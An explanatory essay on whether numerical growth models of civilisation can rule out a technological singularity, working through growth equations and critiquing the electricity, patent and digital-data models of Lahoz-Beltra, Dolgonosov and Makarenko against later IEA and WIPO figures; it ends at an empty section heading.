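# Can a numerical model of civilisation show that human society will never reach a technological singularity? Assumptions, limits and critiques

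## What a singularity is and what a numerical model of civilisation does

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology, usually through self-improving machines, advances beyond human control or prediction. Several researchers have built numerical models to work out whether such an event can happen. A numerical model is a set of equations that a computer solves step by step in time from chosen starting values. In these models, the equations describe the growth of quantities such as knowledge, population, economic output or stored data. Some modellers find that growth levels off and conclude that no singularity is coming, while others find that growth keeps accelerating and predict a date for the singularity.

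Neither conclusion means much until one knows which singularity the modeller meant. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and noted that many writers mix several of them. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, usage is inconsistent and people who work on AI alignment no longer use the term much. Three meanings are enough for judging models.

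### Infinity, fast growth, or machines that surpass people

A mathematical singularity is a finite date at which a quantity in an equation becomes infinite. Hardly anyone expects this to happen to a real quantity. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose own models contain such dates, is not sure that anyone in the field believes the quantity would really become infinite (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The usual view is that the model stops matching reality some time before that date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chan and colleagues, who model AI that automates its own research, likewise take "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their model breaks down. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has misled people into assuming that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, so they ignore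 the whole subject as unphysical.

"Singularity" can also mean a period of growth that is far faster than today's but still finite, which economists can measure. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which gross world product, the total output of the world economy, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a disaster does not count. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares a historical trend of 2.07% a year with scenarios in which growth climbs to 18% or 30%. Output doubles in about 34 years at 2.07%, in a little over four at 18%, and in under three at 30%.

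A singularity can also mean the event that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil described, in which self-improving machines surpass people. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge agreed, and in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) he described superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put more weight on the pace of change. In his chapter *The Six Epochs* (2005), in the Kurzweil Library, he predicts growth so steep that it looks vertical, but adds that mathematically the rates "will still be finite".

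Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, reads Good's passage as anticipating an infinity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, instead treats the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity", "whether or not" anything diverges to infinity. Chalmers seems right, because Good wrote that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind", which describes a finite gap.

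### What goes into a model

A numerical model consists of the quantities it tracks, the equations that link them, the parameters (fixed numbers in the equations), the starting values and the length of the time step. Civilisation is far too big to compute, so modellers represent it with a few quantities, usually population, economic output, knowledge, stored data and energy. Some of these are easy to count, but knowledge isn't, so modellers use a proxy, a measurable quantity such as patents or population, to stand in for it. Kendiukhov uses processor performance as a proxy for the level of artificial intelligence, and he concedes that such measures only correlate with what people usually mean by intelligence.

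A small model that Sandberg describes, from the work of Andrey Korotayev, shows the parts together. It tracks population N and technology T:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here dN/dt is the number of people added per year, and a, b and c are parameters. Population grows until it reaches bT, the number of people that current technology can support. Technology grows in proportion to the number of people, who do the inventing, and to the existing technology, which they build on. The computer calculates both rates from the current values of N and T, multiplies each rate by the length of the time step, adds the results to N and T, and repeats.

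Together, the two equations have a mathematical singularity that is easy to miss when reading them separately. The first puts a ceiling on population, and the second gives exponential growth in technology if population is fixed. But if population stays close to its ceiling, N is roughly bT and the second equation becomes dT/dt = bcT², so doubling the technology makes it grow four times as fast.

Other models include a resource that can run out. Rein Taagepera's 1979 model, which Sandberg also reviews, adds nonrenewable resources to population and technology. If the resources run out first, population saturates and then probably falls. A more recent model similarly includes the internet's stored data and the electricity it needs.

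Sandberg thinks such models are useful mainly for making assumptions explicit and testing how the outcome changes when an assumption does, rather than for forecasting. These uses are more modest than showing that society will never reach a singularity.

### One equation, worked through

Much of the argument over singularities comes down to a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is whatever the model tracks, such as the level of technology. The parameter k sets the pace of growth, and the feedback exponent r sets how strongly the existing level of A speeds up further growth. Ord describes four cases. If r = 0, growth is linear. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If r = 1, growth is exponential, with a constant percentage rate and doubling time. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the percentage rate rises with A and the curve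 reaches infinity at a finite date.

Take k = 0.02 a year and A = 1 at the start, so that A begins by growing at 2% a year whatever the value of r. The exact solutions are short:

- for r = 0.5, A = (1 + 0.01t)²
- for r = 1, A = e^(0.02t)
- for r = 1.5, A = 1/(1 − 0.01t)²

When r = 1.5, the bracket in the denominator shrinks to zero at t = 100, so the result becomes infinite. The table compares the formula's values with those of a logistic curve.

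| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | Logistic, ceiling 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 99 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite | 4.5 |

The two curves nearly coincide after ten years but are far apart after a century. The hyperbolic curve rises mostly at the very end, taking 90 years to get from 1 to 100 and nine more to get from 100 to 10,000.

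In logistic growth, A slows as it approaches a ceiling, K. The equation, which Ord writes in a slightly different form, is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K). While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops, so the graph is an S. With k = 0.02 and K = 10, the curve is steepest around year 110, when A is half of K. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow this way if nature contains only a finite number of useful facts and each discovery makes the next one harder to find. He also notes that some authors use "singularity" for the steepest point of the S, so a model with a firm ceiling can still have a singularity in their sense.

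The time step can also make results misleading. The values in the table come from exact solutions, but computing the r = 1.5 equation in ten-year steps gives A = 13 at year 90, where the true value is 100, and A = 23 at year 100. Shorter steps give closer values, but no fixed step will ever produce an infinity, because the computer only adds a finite amount a finite number of times, as Ord points out for feedback in discrete steps generally. Finite output is therefore no evidence that the equation lacks a mathematical singularity. The modeller has to solve the equation, or keep shrinking the step and check whether the results converge.

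Equations of the form kA^r produce a mathematical singularity exactly when r is above 1. Some other equations produce growth faster than any exponential but never reach infinity in finite time.

### What a ceiling rules out

A literal infinity is easy to rule out. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proves that capability cannot become infinite in finite time if physical limits on heat and communication weaken the feedback enough. Even without this proof, Chalmers observes that finite energy is enough to stop endless doublings of speed and intelligence. Sandberg adds that because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so any growth that needs material resources must eventually slow to roughly that pace.

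If A on the r = 1.5 curve in the table stops growing when it reaches 1,000, there is no mathematical singularity, but growth can still be very fast. From about year 92, A grows by more than 30% a year, and it rises from about 150 to 1,000 in the five years before it hits the ceiling. If A is world output, that is explosive growth by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. A high ceiling does little to limit the speed of growth, so a model has to limit speed as well as the final level to rule out very fast growth.

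The event that Good described is harder still to exclude. It depends on whether the ceiling lies above or below the human level, and Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limits of what physics allows. If he is right, machines could pass people by a wide margin and then level off. The event doesn't require accelerating growth either. Kendiukhov separates a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it goes to infinity in finite time, and notes that linear or even slower growth can lead to the weak kind. Sandberg calls this a "linear takeover". Suppose people score a constant 100 on some scale while machines start at 10 and gain 3 points a year. The machines reach the human level in year 30 and then pass it.

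Many models of civilisation cannot rule out machines overtaking people, because they have no variable for machine intelligence. An equation for the world's total knowledge or stored data, for example, does not distinguish between knowledge that people produce and knowledge that machines produce, so machines could overtake people without any visible change in the curve.

Kendiukhov notes that if machine intelligence did go to infinity, it would pass every other threshold on the way. But showing that it will not go to infinity does not show that it will stay below any of those lower thresholds.

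### "Never", "not soon" and "not with present technology"

Negative claims also differ in strength, and each strength needs its own kind of evidence.

"Never" covers every technology that anyone might invent. To support it, a modeller would need to derive a ceiling from physics, rather than from a curve fitted to recent data, and show that the ceiling lies below the level at which a singularity would occur. If the claim is about fast growth, the modeller also needs a speed limit. These limits must be quantified. Erdil and Besiroglu find that many people who appeal to physical limits or scarce inputs never work out how much acceleration those limits would still permit. Choosing a value of r that rules out a singularity does not support "never" either, because it assumes the conclusion. Sandberg found that published models of economic growth often seem to avoid explosive growth by selecting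 equations that preclude it.

A singularity might also fail to happen for reasons unrelated to limits. Chalmers lists disasters, a lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. He calls these "defeaters" and argues only that superintelligence will arise in their absence. A model without a term for war or legislation cannot be used to estimate how likely either is. A civilisation that bans a singularity it could have reached is also very different from one that physical limits prevent from reaching it.

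"Not soon" is a claim about dates, so it needs measured rates with realistic error margins, and preferably an out-of-sample test, which uses data that the modeller did not use to set the parameters. Small errors can shift the date considerably. In the worked example, the infinity falls at year 1/((r − 1)k). Lowering r from 1.5 to 1.4 moves it from year 100 to year 125, and r = 1.1 moves it to year 500. Claims about dates can also be checked once the dates pass. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended. Some arguments for a singularity are compatible with "not soon". Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI to appear and decades for each step after that, so a model that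 shows no singularity by 2100 does not contradict his argument.

"Not with present technology" is the weakest claim and the easiest to support. The modeller has to show that growth at the current rate would exhaust today's supplies at today's efficiencies, such as the energy that computers use per calculation. Whether the result holds in the future depends on whether those efficiencies improve. Vinge's essay describes a 1992 workshop on thinking machines where a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could have put the hardware of the time ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If performance doubles every 18 months, the rate that Kendiukhov uses, a gap of that size closes in about 50 years. Vinge gave the gap as a reason why the singularity might never come, but he also supposed that engineers would fail to automate the design of better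 hardware and that performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. The gap alone supports only a delay, and a claim of "never" also requires showing that the improvement stops.

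## The view that electricity runs out first

The biomathematician Rafael Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, argued that the world will run short of electricity before a singularity can arrive. He modelled the growth of the data stored on the internet, compared it with the world's electricity output, and concluded that the internet will need all of that output by about 2062. Thinkers in the 1920s coined "noosphere" for human thought, which they pictured as a layer around the Earth on top of the layer of living things. Lahoz-Beltra uses the word to mean the internet, so his "crisis of noosphere" is a power shortage. Lahoz-Beltra (2018) republished the argument in a journal under the same title, with the same model and numbers.

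### Knowledge needs hardware, and hardware needs power

He criticises Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", according to which computing and several other technologies improve exponentially. He objects that such a forecast assumes unlimited energy and resources. He argues that knowledge needs a physical medium, just as genetic information needs DNA. For most of history that medium was stone, papyrus or paper, which need no power once the writing is done, whereas a data centre uses electricity for as long as it runs.

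He also relies on work that classifies societies by how they obtain energy, including T. J. Garrett's model of civilisation as a heat engine. According to this work, a civilisation that outgrows its energy budget collapses unless it finds a more efficient technology in time. He spends much of the paper on what that technology might be.

The argument has much in its favour. It doesn't depend on any view about how hard it is to build intelligent machines, and electricity is easier to measure than knowledge. The mathematics is also sound. If the internet's workload grows by a larger percentage each year than the electricity supply, then eventually either the hardware becomes more efficient or the growth slows. Researchers still make similar arguments. *Save 2050* (2026) links large cities to super-exponential growth in output, and that growth to energy use, waste heat and environmental damage.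 It hypothesises that the technological and environmental upheavals may happen in the same historical period.

### A model with no electricity in it

Lahoz-Beltra ran three simulations, which he calls scenarios. Scenario 1 has one equation:

dy/dt = k1·y

Here y is the amount of information on the internet in exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and k1 is its growth rate. The solution is y = y0·e^(k1·t), where y0 is the starting amount. This is exponential growth, the case r = 1 of the general equation in the previous section, so the curve has neither a mathematical singularity nor a ceiling.

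He starts the curve at 1,000 exabytes in 2013 and says that this is probably too low. Another estimate he cites confirms this. It puts the United States alone at 898 exabytes, nearly a third of the world total, so the total would be about 2,700. The error hardly matters, because data that double every two years make up the difference in under three years.

He treats electricity separately, using two figures from news websites: information technology uses 2% of the world's electricity, and the internet draws 30 billion watts, the output of 30 nuclear power plants. Together these imply that the world's electricity equals the output of 1,500 such plants. He forecasts that the internet will need 990 plants in 2045, or 66% of the world's electricity, and all 1,500 by 2062. After that he expects the noosphere to collapse, and possibly part of the biosphere with it.

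These electricity forecasts do not come from the simulation, and the crisis the paper is named after appears only in the text. The simulation's code, printed in an appendix, has a single variable, y, and stops in 2030. No term links the data to the power supply, so the curve would keep rising at the same rate even with no electricity.

### The internet as predator, electricity as prey

Scenarios 2 and 3 do include electricity. Scenario 2 uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists apply to foxes and rabbits. Electricity, E, is the prey, and the size of the internet, S, is the predator:

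dE/dt = E(k1 − k3·S)

dS/dt = S(−k2 + k3·E)

If the internet is very small, electricity production grows exponentially at the rate k1, which has a different meaning here than in Scenario 1. If there is no electricity, the internet shrinks at the rate k2. The parameter k3 sets how strongly the two interact. As electricity builds up, the internet grows and depletes it. The internet then shrinks for lack of electricity, and electricity recovers.

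Lahoz-Beltra sets k1 = 1, k2 = 10 and k3 = 1, and starts with E = 0.02 and S = 1. Both rates of change are zero at E = 10 and S = 1, so a system that began there would stay there. His starting point is far from those values, so the swings are large. Solving the equations with his values gives an electricity supply (E) that moves between 0.02 and about 83, and an internet (S) that grows to about 57 and then shrinks to about 10^−23. If S = 1 stands for 1,000 exabytes, that low point is less than a hundredth of a byte. He presents the cycles as coexistence, and as a sign that the internet and its power supply can balance. The internet always recovers in the equations because a continuous quantity can regrow from any positive value, but a real internet with no data left could not recover.

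Scenario 3 subtracts a further term, k4·E², from the first equation to represent the depletion of energy resources, with k4 = 0.01. The new term gives electricity a ceiling of 100 and damps the swings, so the system settles at E = 10 and S = 0.9. He concludes that an equilibrium is possible even under moderate depletion. With his other values unchanged, the internet settles at a size of 1 − 10·k4, which falls to zero at k4 = 0.1, ten times the value he uses. He offers no measurement of k4, or of any other parameter in these two scenarios, that would show which case resembles the real world.

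The two scenarios add the feedback from power to data that Scenario 1 lacks. They also introduce the idea of designing an internet that shrinks when power is scarce and grows when it is plentiful. He fairly calls the model a "metaphor" and a "thinkertoy", but it has one sign backwards as a description of a real power system. In the equations, a large internet makes power stations disappear, whereas in reality large demand gives investors a reason to build more of them. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which tracks energy use worldwide, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may power data centres by 2030. It adds that the AI boom could speed up deployment across the electricity sector if the spending continues and governments support it.

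### Checking the arithmetic

The growth rate in Scenario 1 is wrong. Lahoz-Beltra assumes that data double every two years but sets k1 = 2, apparently using the doubling time as the growth rate. The doubling time of e^(k1·t) is ln 2/k1, so with k1 = 2 the data double about every four months. Doubling every two years would require k1 = 0.35. In his introduction, he gives a different figure, a doubling of human knowledge every 12 months.

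The table shows the results for all three. The last column gives the year when the internet would need all the world's electricity if its power use grew in step with its data, starting from 2% in 2013 and with world output fixed, as he assumes.

| Growth of data | Exabytes in 2030 | Exabytes in 2045 | Internet needs 100% of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = 2, as in the code | 5.8 × 10^17 | 6.2 × 10^30 | end of 2014 |
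| Doubling every 12 months | 1.3 × 10^8 | 4.3 × 10^12 | 2018 |
| Doubling every two years | 3.6 × 10^5 | 6.6 × 10^7 | 2024 |

His figure for 2030, around 10^17 exabytes, belongs to the first row. His figure for 2045, 4.295 × 10^12, belongs to the second, because it equals 1,000 × 2^32 to the last digit he prints and 2045 is 32 years after 2013. Together, the two figures imply that the world's stored data will shrink by more than 99.99% between 2030 and 2045. Neither figure matches the two-year doubling he says he assumes.

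He writes that the 2030 figure is almost double the age of the universe and 21% of the number of atoms in it. He gives these as 10^9 and 10^78, respectively. In both comparisons, he divides the exponents (17/9 ≈ 1.9 and 17/78 ≈ 0.22) instead of the numbers. The number 10^17 is smaller than 10^78 by a factor of 10^61.

The electricity forecasts follow yet another rule. He does not show how he reached 990 and 1,500 plants, but both fit a straight line on which the internet needs another 30 plants every year: 30 × 33 = 990 for 2045, and 30 × 50 = 1,500 for 2062. He probably used this linear rule, because an exponential curve from 30 plants in 2013 to 1,500 in 2062 would give about 390 in 2045, far below his 990.

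The paper warns about the dangers of exponential growth, but it seems to forecast its central quantity, electricity use, as growing linearly. If electricity use had grown as fast as the data, the crisis would have come much sooner. Growing from 2% to 100% is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings, which would take about 11 years if data double every two years.

By mixing the two rules, he also implicitly assumes an enormous improvement in technology, although he meant to hold it fixed with the phrase "with current technology". On his figures, data grow 4.3-billion-fold between 2013 and 2045 while electricity use grows only 33-fold, so the energy needed per exabyte must fall by a factor of about 130 million.

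He does, however, hold world electricity output fixed at 1,500 plants for half a century. If output grew by 3% a year instead, an internet that added 30 plants a year would take at most about 26% of the world's electricity, in the mid-2040s, and its share would then fall because exponential growth eventually outpaces linear growth. Mistakenly assuming a fixed supply brings the crisis forward, while mistakenly assuming linear growth in the internet's demand delays it, and the 2062 date has no good support.

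The journal version fixed none of these problems. It kept k1 = 2, the 2013 start and every forecast. Yet at the growth rate in Lahoz-Beltra's code, electricity would have run out three years before he submitted the paper in January 2018. The tone is slightly milder, and the answer to whether Scenario 1 is sustainable changed from "definitely not" to "it doesn't seem that way". The paper seems to have received no published reply.

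### What data centres have used since

Later data can test the electricity forecast more directly than any other part of the model. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity, after growing by 12% a year for five years. The IEA puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh, about what 55 one-gigawatt nuclear plants produce running all year.

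The agency's overview page *Artificial intelligence* also gives the 2025 share as 1.5%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) puts world consumption that year at 28,600 TWh, so 485 TWh is about 1.7%. The difference is too small to matter here. On the straight-line projection, the internet would have needed 390 plants and 26% of the world's electricity in 2025. With a two-year doubling and no gain in efficiency, it would have used all of the world's electricity in 2024.

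The comparison is not quite fair, because data centres are a narrower category than Lahoz-Beltra's. His 2% covers "Internet and other forms of information technology", which would include phones, home computers and routers. But the shortfall is far too big for those devices to explain. For the straight line to be right, all information technology outside data centres would have had to use about 14 times as much electricity as data centres did in 2025.

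Better efficiency probably explains most of the gap. His starting figure of 30 billion watts is about 263 TWh a year, so 485 TWh is less than double that. If data did double every two years, it grew 64-fold over the same 12 years, and the energy needed per exabyte fell roughly 35-fold. This estimate is rough because the two totals may not cover the same equipment.

AI's energy efficiency has recently improved much faster. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year because of better software and chips. But tasks differ in how much computation they need, and the mix of tasks is changing. Generating video, working through long chains of reasoning and running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than producing simple text. The number of users is also growing. As a result, total data-centre consumption rose by 17% in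 2025, and consumption in AI-focused data centres rose by 50%.

This is the best evidence on the paper's side, since efficiency can improve at a record pace while electricity use still rises. The date of 2062 is not absurd. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 17% a year and world consumption by 3%, the rates for 2025, data centres would take all of the world's electricity in about 2057. With the 12% growth of the five years to 2024, the date would be about 2074. These dates are not forecasts. They come from extending a percentage for decades, which is the paper's own criticism of Kurzweil, and rising prices would slow the growth long before data centres took all the electricity.

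Shortages are already slowing the growth of data centres. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand, and thinks bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely. Its latest World Energy Outlook raises the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The outlook lists grid connections, memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment as the main constraints. Transmission lines can take three to five times longer to complete than renewable power projects, which take one to five years, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (2026).

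These constraints limit how fast computing can grow over the next several years, but they don't show where that growth must stop. A doubling of data-centre electricity use in five years is still substantial growth. Construction times and supply chains are a better basis for an electricity argument against very fast growth than the share of world output that data centres might take in 2062. The physical limits on energy and heat are separate and much higher.

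### What "current technology" leaves open

Lahoz-Beltra claims less than his title might suggest. He writes that it is "impossible" for our civilisation to reach the singularity in the near future, but he limits this claim to today's hardware and states that he does not deny a singularity could happen. In the journal version, he writes that "singularity is unattainable with current technology". This is the weakest of the three kinds of negative claim set out in the previous section.

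He also sketches a way around the limit, an "N-computer" that would store knowledge in DNA and process it with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules. The machines would copy themselves when power was plentiful and shut down when it was scarce, following the cycles of Scenario 2. He admits that the idea is highly speculative. The internet did not need such machines in the following decade, because ordinary servers became more efficient.

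Even the weak claim does not follow from the paper's numbers. The paper is meant to rebut Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity by 2045, and Vinge, whose date it gives as 2030. Its straight-line forecast has the internet using 36% of the world's electricity in 2030, 66% in 2045 and all of it only in 2062, 17 years after Kurzweil's date. Someone who accepted every figure in the paper could still expect a singularity in 2045, though electricity would be very expensive by then.

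To close that gap, he would need to say how much electricity a singularity requires. He cannot get that figure from his model because, like many models of civilisation, it has no variable for machine intelligence. Scenario 1 measures bytes, while Scenarios 2 and 3 track the size of the internet and its power supply. He explains that information becomes knowledge only when someone or something finds patterns in it, but his equation gives a petabyte of security footage the same weight as a petabyte of physics. His other objections to the singularity do not close the gap either, since he takes them from other writers, chiefly from Theodore Modis's argument that exponential trends turn into S-curves.

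The supply of power would be a serious obstacle if machines needed most of the internet's electricity to surpass people, but the rest of the internet's use would hardly matter if a few large data centres were enough. Electricity totals cannot settle which is true, because they are a poor measure of what the machines are doing. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume today.

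## The view that knowledge growth levels off

Other modellers track knowledge itself instead of data or electricity, and argue that its growth must slow down. Boris Dolgonosov, an independent researcher who used to head an ecological modelling laboratory in Moscow, comes closest to saying that a singularity will never happen. In *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026), he writes that "singularity cannot be achieved due to resource limitations, primarily energy". He means a mathematical singularity, which is easy to rule out. His model goes further by also giving a level at which growth stops, which he fits to real data.

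### Growth, a brake and losses

The model has one main equation:

dv/dt = a·v²(1 − b·v) − c·v

Here v is the rate at which a civilisation produces knowledge, not the amount it already has. The coefficients a, b and c are positive.

The term a·v² represents existing knowledge helping to produce new knowledge. Dolgonosov calls this autocatalysis, after chemical reactions whose products speed them up. He reasons that each discovery connects with earlier ones and leads to new hypotheses. With only this term, the model has the form dA/dt = kA^r with r = 2, so growth is hyperbolic and v becomes infinite after 1/(a·v0) years, where v0 is the starting rate. He asserts the exponent of 2 without estimating it from data.

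The factor (1 − b·v) reduces the growth term as v rises. It represents shortages of energy, materials, people, money and computing power, as well as environmental limits such as the heat that computing releases. The factor is close to 1 and has little effect while v is small. It falls to zero, along with the growth term, when v reaches 1/b, which Dolgonosov calls the "planetary barrier".

The last term, c·v, removes a fixed percentage of v each year. It represents knowledge that becomes obsolete, the effort of filtering out false information, and society's resistance to new ideas.

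Dividing the equation by v gives the percentage growth rate, a·v(1 − b·v) − c, so production grows only while a·v(1 − b·v) exceeds c. This first term is zero at v = 0, peaks at a/(4b) when v is half the barrier, and returns to zero at the barrier. If c is above the peak, losses exceed gains at every v and production dies out. This condition, c > a/(4b), can be rewritten as bc/a > 1/4, which gives Dolgonosov's threshold of 1/4.

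If bc/a is below 1/4, gains and losses balance at two values of v. The upper value is a plateau to which v returns after a disturbance, unless the disturbance pushes v below the lower value, which is a tipping point.

| bc/a | Starting rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Between tipping point and plateau | Rises to the plateau |
| Below 1/4 | Above the plateau | Declines to the plateau |
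| Below 1/4 | Below the tipping point | Collapses to zero |
| Exactly 1/4 | Above half the barrier | Declines to half the barrier |
| Exactly 1/4 | Below half the barrier | Collapses to zero |
| Above 1/4 | Any | Collapses to zero |

On the plateau, the rate of growth is constant, so knowledge still increases by the same amount every year, forever. It can't become infinite in a finite time, but this steady growth would still be enough for machines to overtake people.

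### The fit to patents

Dolgonosov uses the number of international applications filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) as a proxy for knowledge. The treaty lets an inventor seek protection in many countries with one application. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, has data on these filings from 1978 onward. Dolgonosov starts the model in 1900 at 15,000 filings a year and compares it with the data from 1998 onward. His coefficients are a = 0.833 per million filings, b = 3.33 years per million and c = 0.01 a year.

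Without the brake or the losses, v would become infinite after 1/(0.833 × 0.015) = 80 years, in 1980. With both included, bc/a is 0.04, well below 1/4. The barrier is 300,000 filings a year, the plateau is about 287,000 and the tipping point is about 12,500. If production in 1900 had been below 12,500 instead of the assumed 15,000, knowledge production in the model would die out.

Losses of knowledge cause most of the delay after 1980. At the start, existing knowledge generates new knowledge at about 1.2% a year, while losses remove 1%. Even without the brake, the losses delay the point where the model reaches infinity from 1980 to 2061. But Dolgonosov based the loss rate, c, on a rough guess that a technology lasts about 100 years, rather than fitting it to data.

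The filings have flattened. According to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026), applicants filed about 275,900 PCT applications in 2025, which is 96% of the model's plateau. Filings grew by an average of only 0.1% a year from 2020 to 2025.

### Where the ceiling comes from

This agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Any positive b gives the equation a ceiling, so the data can only help set its height. Dolgonosov sets that height from the recent plateau of roughly 300,000 filings a year, so the model will reproduce the plateau. He attributes the slowdown to resources and the environment, but uses no figures for energy, heat or materials to set b.

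He also leaves out the first two decades of filings, 1978 to 1997, because a new filing system needs time before its numbers reflect how much people are inventing. This reason is sensible, but he worked out how long it took by comparing the model with the data. He therefore used the model to decide which data to test it against.

The starting point is hard to defend too. No PCT filings existed in 1900, so the starting value of 15,000 stands for inventive activity that nobody counted in this form. If the equation is run backwards from 1900, the value approaches the tipping point but never falls below it, so even in the Stone Age knowledge production would have been equivalent to at least 12,500 filings a year. Dolgonosov could reply that the coefficients were different in earlier eras. He does say that they changed when computers spread in the 1960s and 1970s, but his patent curve uses the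 same coefficients from 1900 to the present.

The formula Dolgonosov uses to draw the curve, which links time to accumulated knowledge, also contains a mistake. One term has the factor 1/(2μ), where μ is his symbol for bc/a, but integrating his equation gives 1/μ. His formulas for the other two ranges of bc/a are correct on this point. The printed formula gives about 279,000 filings for 2025, very close to the real figure. Solving the equation correctly with the same values gives about 27,000, and filings do not reach 275,900 until about 2111.

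So the published match seems to depend on the mistake. The correct solution can still give the right total for 2025 if it starts from about 20,000 filings in 1900 instead of 15,000. But nobody can check either starting value, and raising the value by a third moves the steep part of the curve by almost a century.

Dolgonosov himself expects the plateau to be temporary. He argues that the patent curve formed before AI was useful in engineering, and that filings will start growing again as engineers adopt it. He describes this as a phase transition, a jump to new coefficients, and thinks development proceeds through a series of these transitions, with each breakthrough bringing a new rise and then a new plateau.

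In his account, AI mainly raises a, the strength of the feedback. Raising a alone would barely lift the plateau, because it can never exceed the barrier of 300,000, which is less than 5% above the plateau's present level. Filings can go much higher only if b falls. He lists lowering b as one of AI's tasks, but in the version of the model where the coefficients change with knowledge, b only rises, so nothing in the equation produces the breakthrough he expects.

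In his only simulation with changing coefficients, he assumes that the brake and losses together strengthen faster than the feedback. Production climbs to what looks like a plateau, then declines to zero after about 2.1 million time units. If one unit is four years, as in the patent fit, that is more than eight million years, so this collapse is irrelevant to forecasts for this century.

The "never" therefore rests on physical barriers that he describes in words: the minimum energy needed to change a bit, the heat the planet can shed, and the density at which matter can store data. He expects heat to be the first limit and suggests moving energy-intensive industry off the planet to get around it. He closes the paper by predicting that discoveries made with AI will create a "vertical takeoff" of progress, so his argument does not rule out very fast growth.

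The latest patent filings do not yet show the renewed growth. They rose by 0.7% in 2025, and WIPO attributes part of the increase to information and communication technology. Published applications in semiconductors rose by 6.1%, although Dolgonosov thinks that physical limits on chipmaking already restrict patenting in microelectronics. Filings from China rose by 5.3%, while those from the United States, Germany and Japan fell for the third year in a row. A worldwide shortage of resources would not obviously produce these opposite national trends.

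Another count of patents shows no plateau. Applications at all the world's patent offices rose by 4.9% in 2024 to a record 3.7 million, the fifth straight year of growth, according to China Daily's *China Again World's Top Patent Filer* (2025). Chinese applicants filed 1.8 million of them. Neither count measures knowledge well, since companies file for legal and commercial reasons and can choose whether to use the PCT, whose share of applications filed abroad fell from 55.7% in 2022 to 53.3% in 2024. But if Dolgonosov had used the worldwide count, he would have had no plateau from which to estimate b. Scientific preprints don't provide one either, because their number is still increasing.

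### A ceiling for digital data

Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, fitted a ceiling before there was any plateau to see. Andrey Makarenko, a Russian systems researcher, modelled V, the amount of digital data that the world produces each year, with a logistic curve:

V = 13,200/(1 + 391·e^(−0.451(T − 2002)))

V is in exabytes and T is the year. The curve levels off at 13,200 exabytes, or 13.2 zettabytes, a year. It reaches half that level in 2015 and 90% of it by 2020. Makarenko concluded that there would be no "explosion" as 2030 approached, because civilisation follows the logistic function.

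He had seven data points, for 2006 to 2012, and the last two cannot have been complete counts when he posted the paper in 2011. Even the 2012 value is only 19% of his ceiling. An exponential curve fits the data almost as well as the logistic one (correlations of 0.9997 and 0.9999). They differ by less than 1% in 2012, but for 2020 the logistic curve gives about 12 zettabytes and the exponential about 64. No one can tell from the early part of a curve where its ceiling is, or whether it has one.

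Makarenko also ran both curves backwards to find when the world first produced one bit of digital data a year. He compared the results with 1883, the average date of events such as the invention of the telegraph, the Baudot code and early computers. The exponential curve gives 1885 and the logistic curve 1898, so the exponential does better by his own test. However, averaging the dates of inventions is not a serious way to date the digital era.

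He rejected the exponential for a different reason. Under it, people would produce more bits in 2342 than there are elementary particles in the universe, about 10^80. This is a good argument that growth must stop somewhere, but it doesn't support the figure of 13.2 zettabytes, which is about 10^23 bits, a factor of 10^57 below the particle count.

### Every exponential as the start of an S-curve

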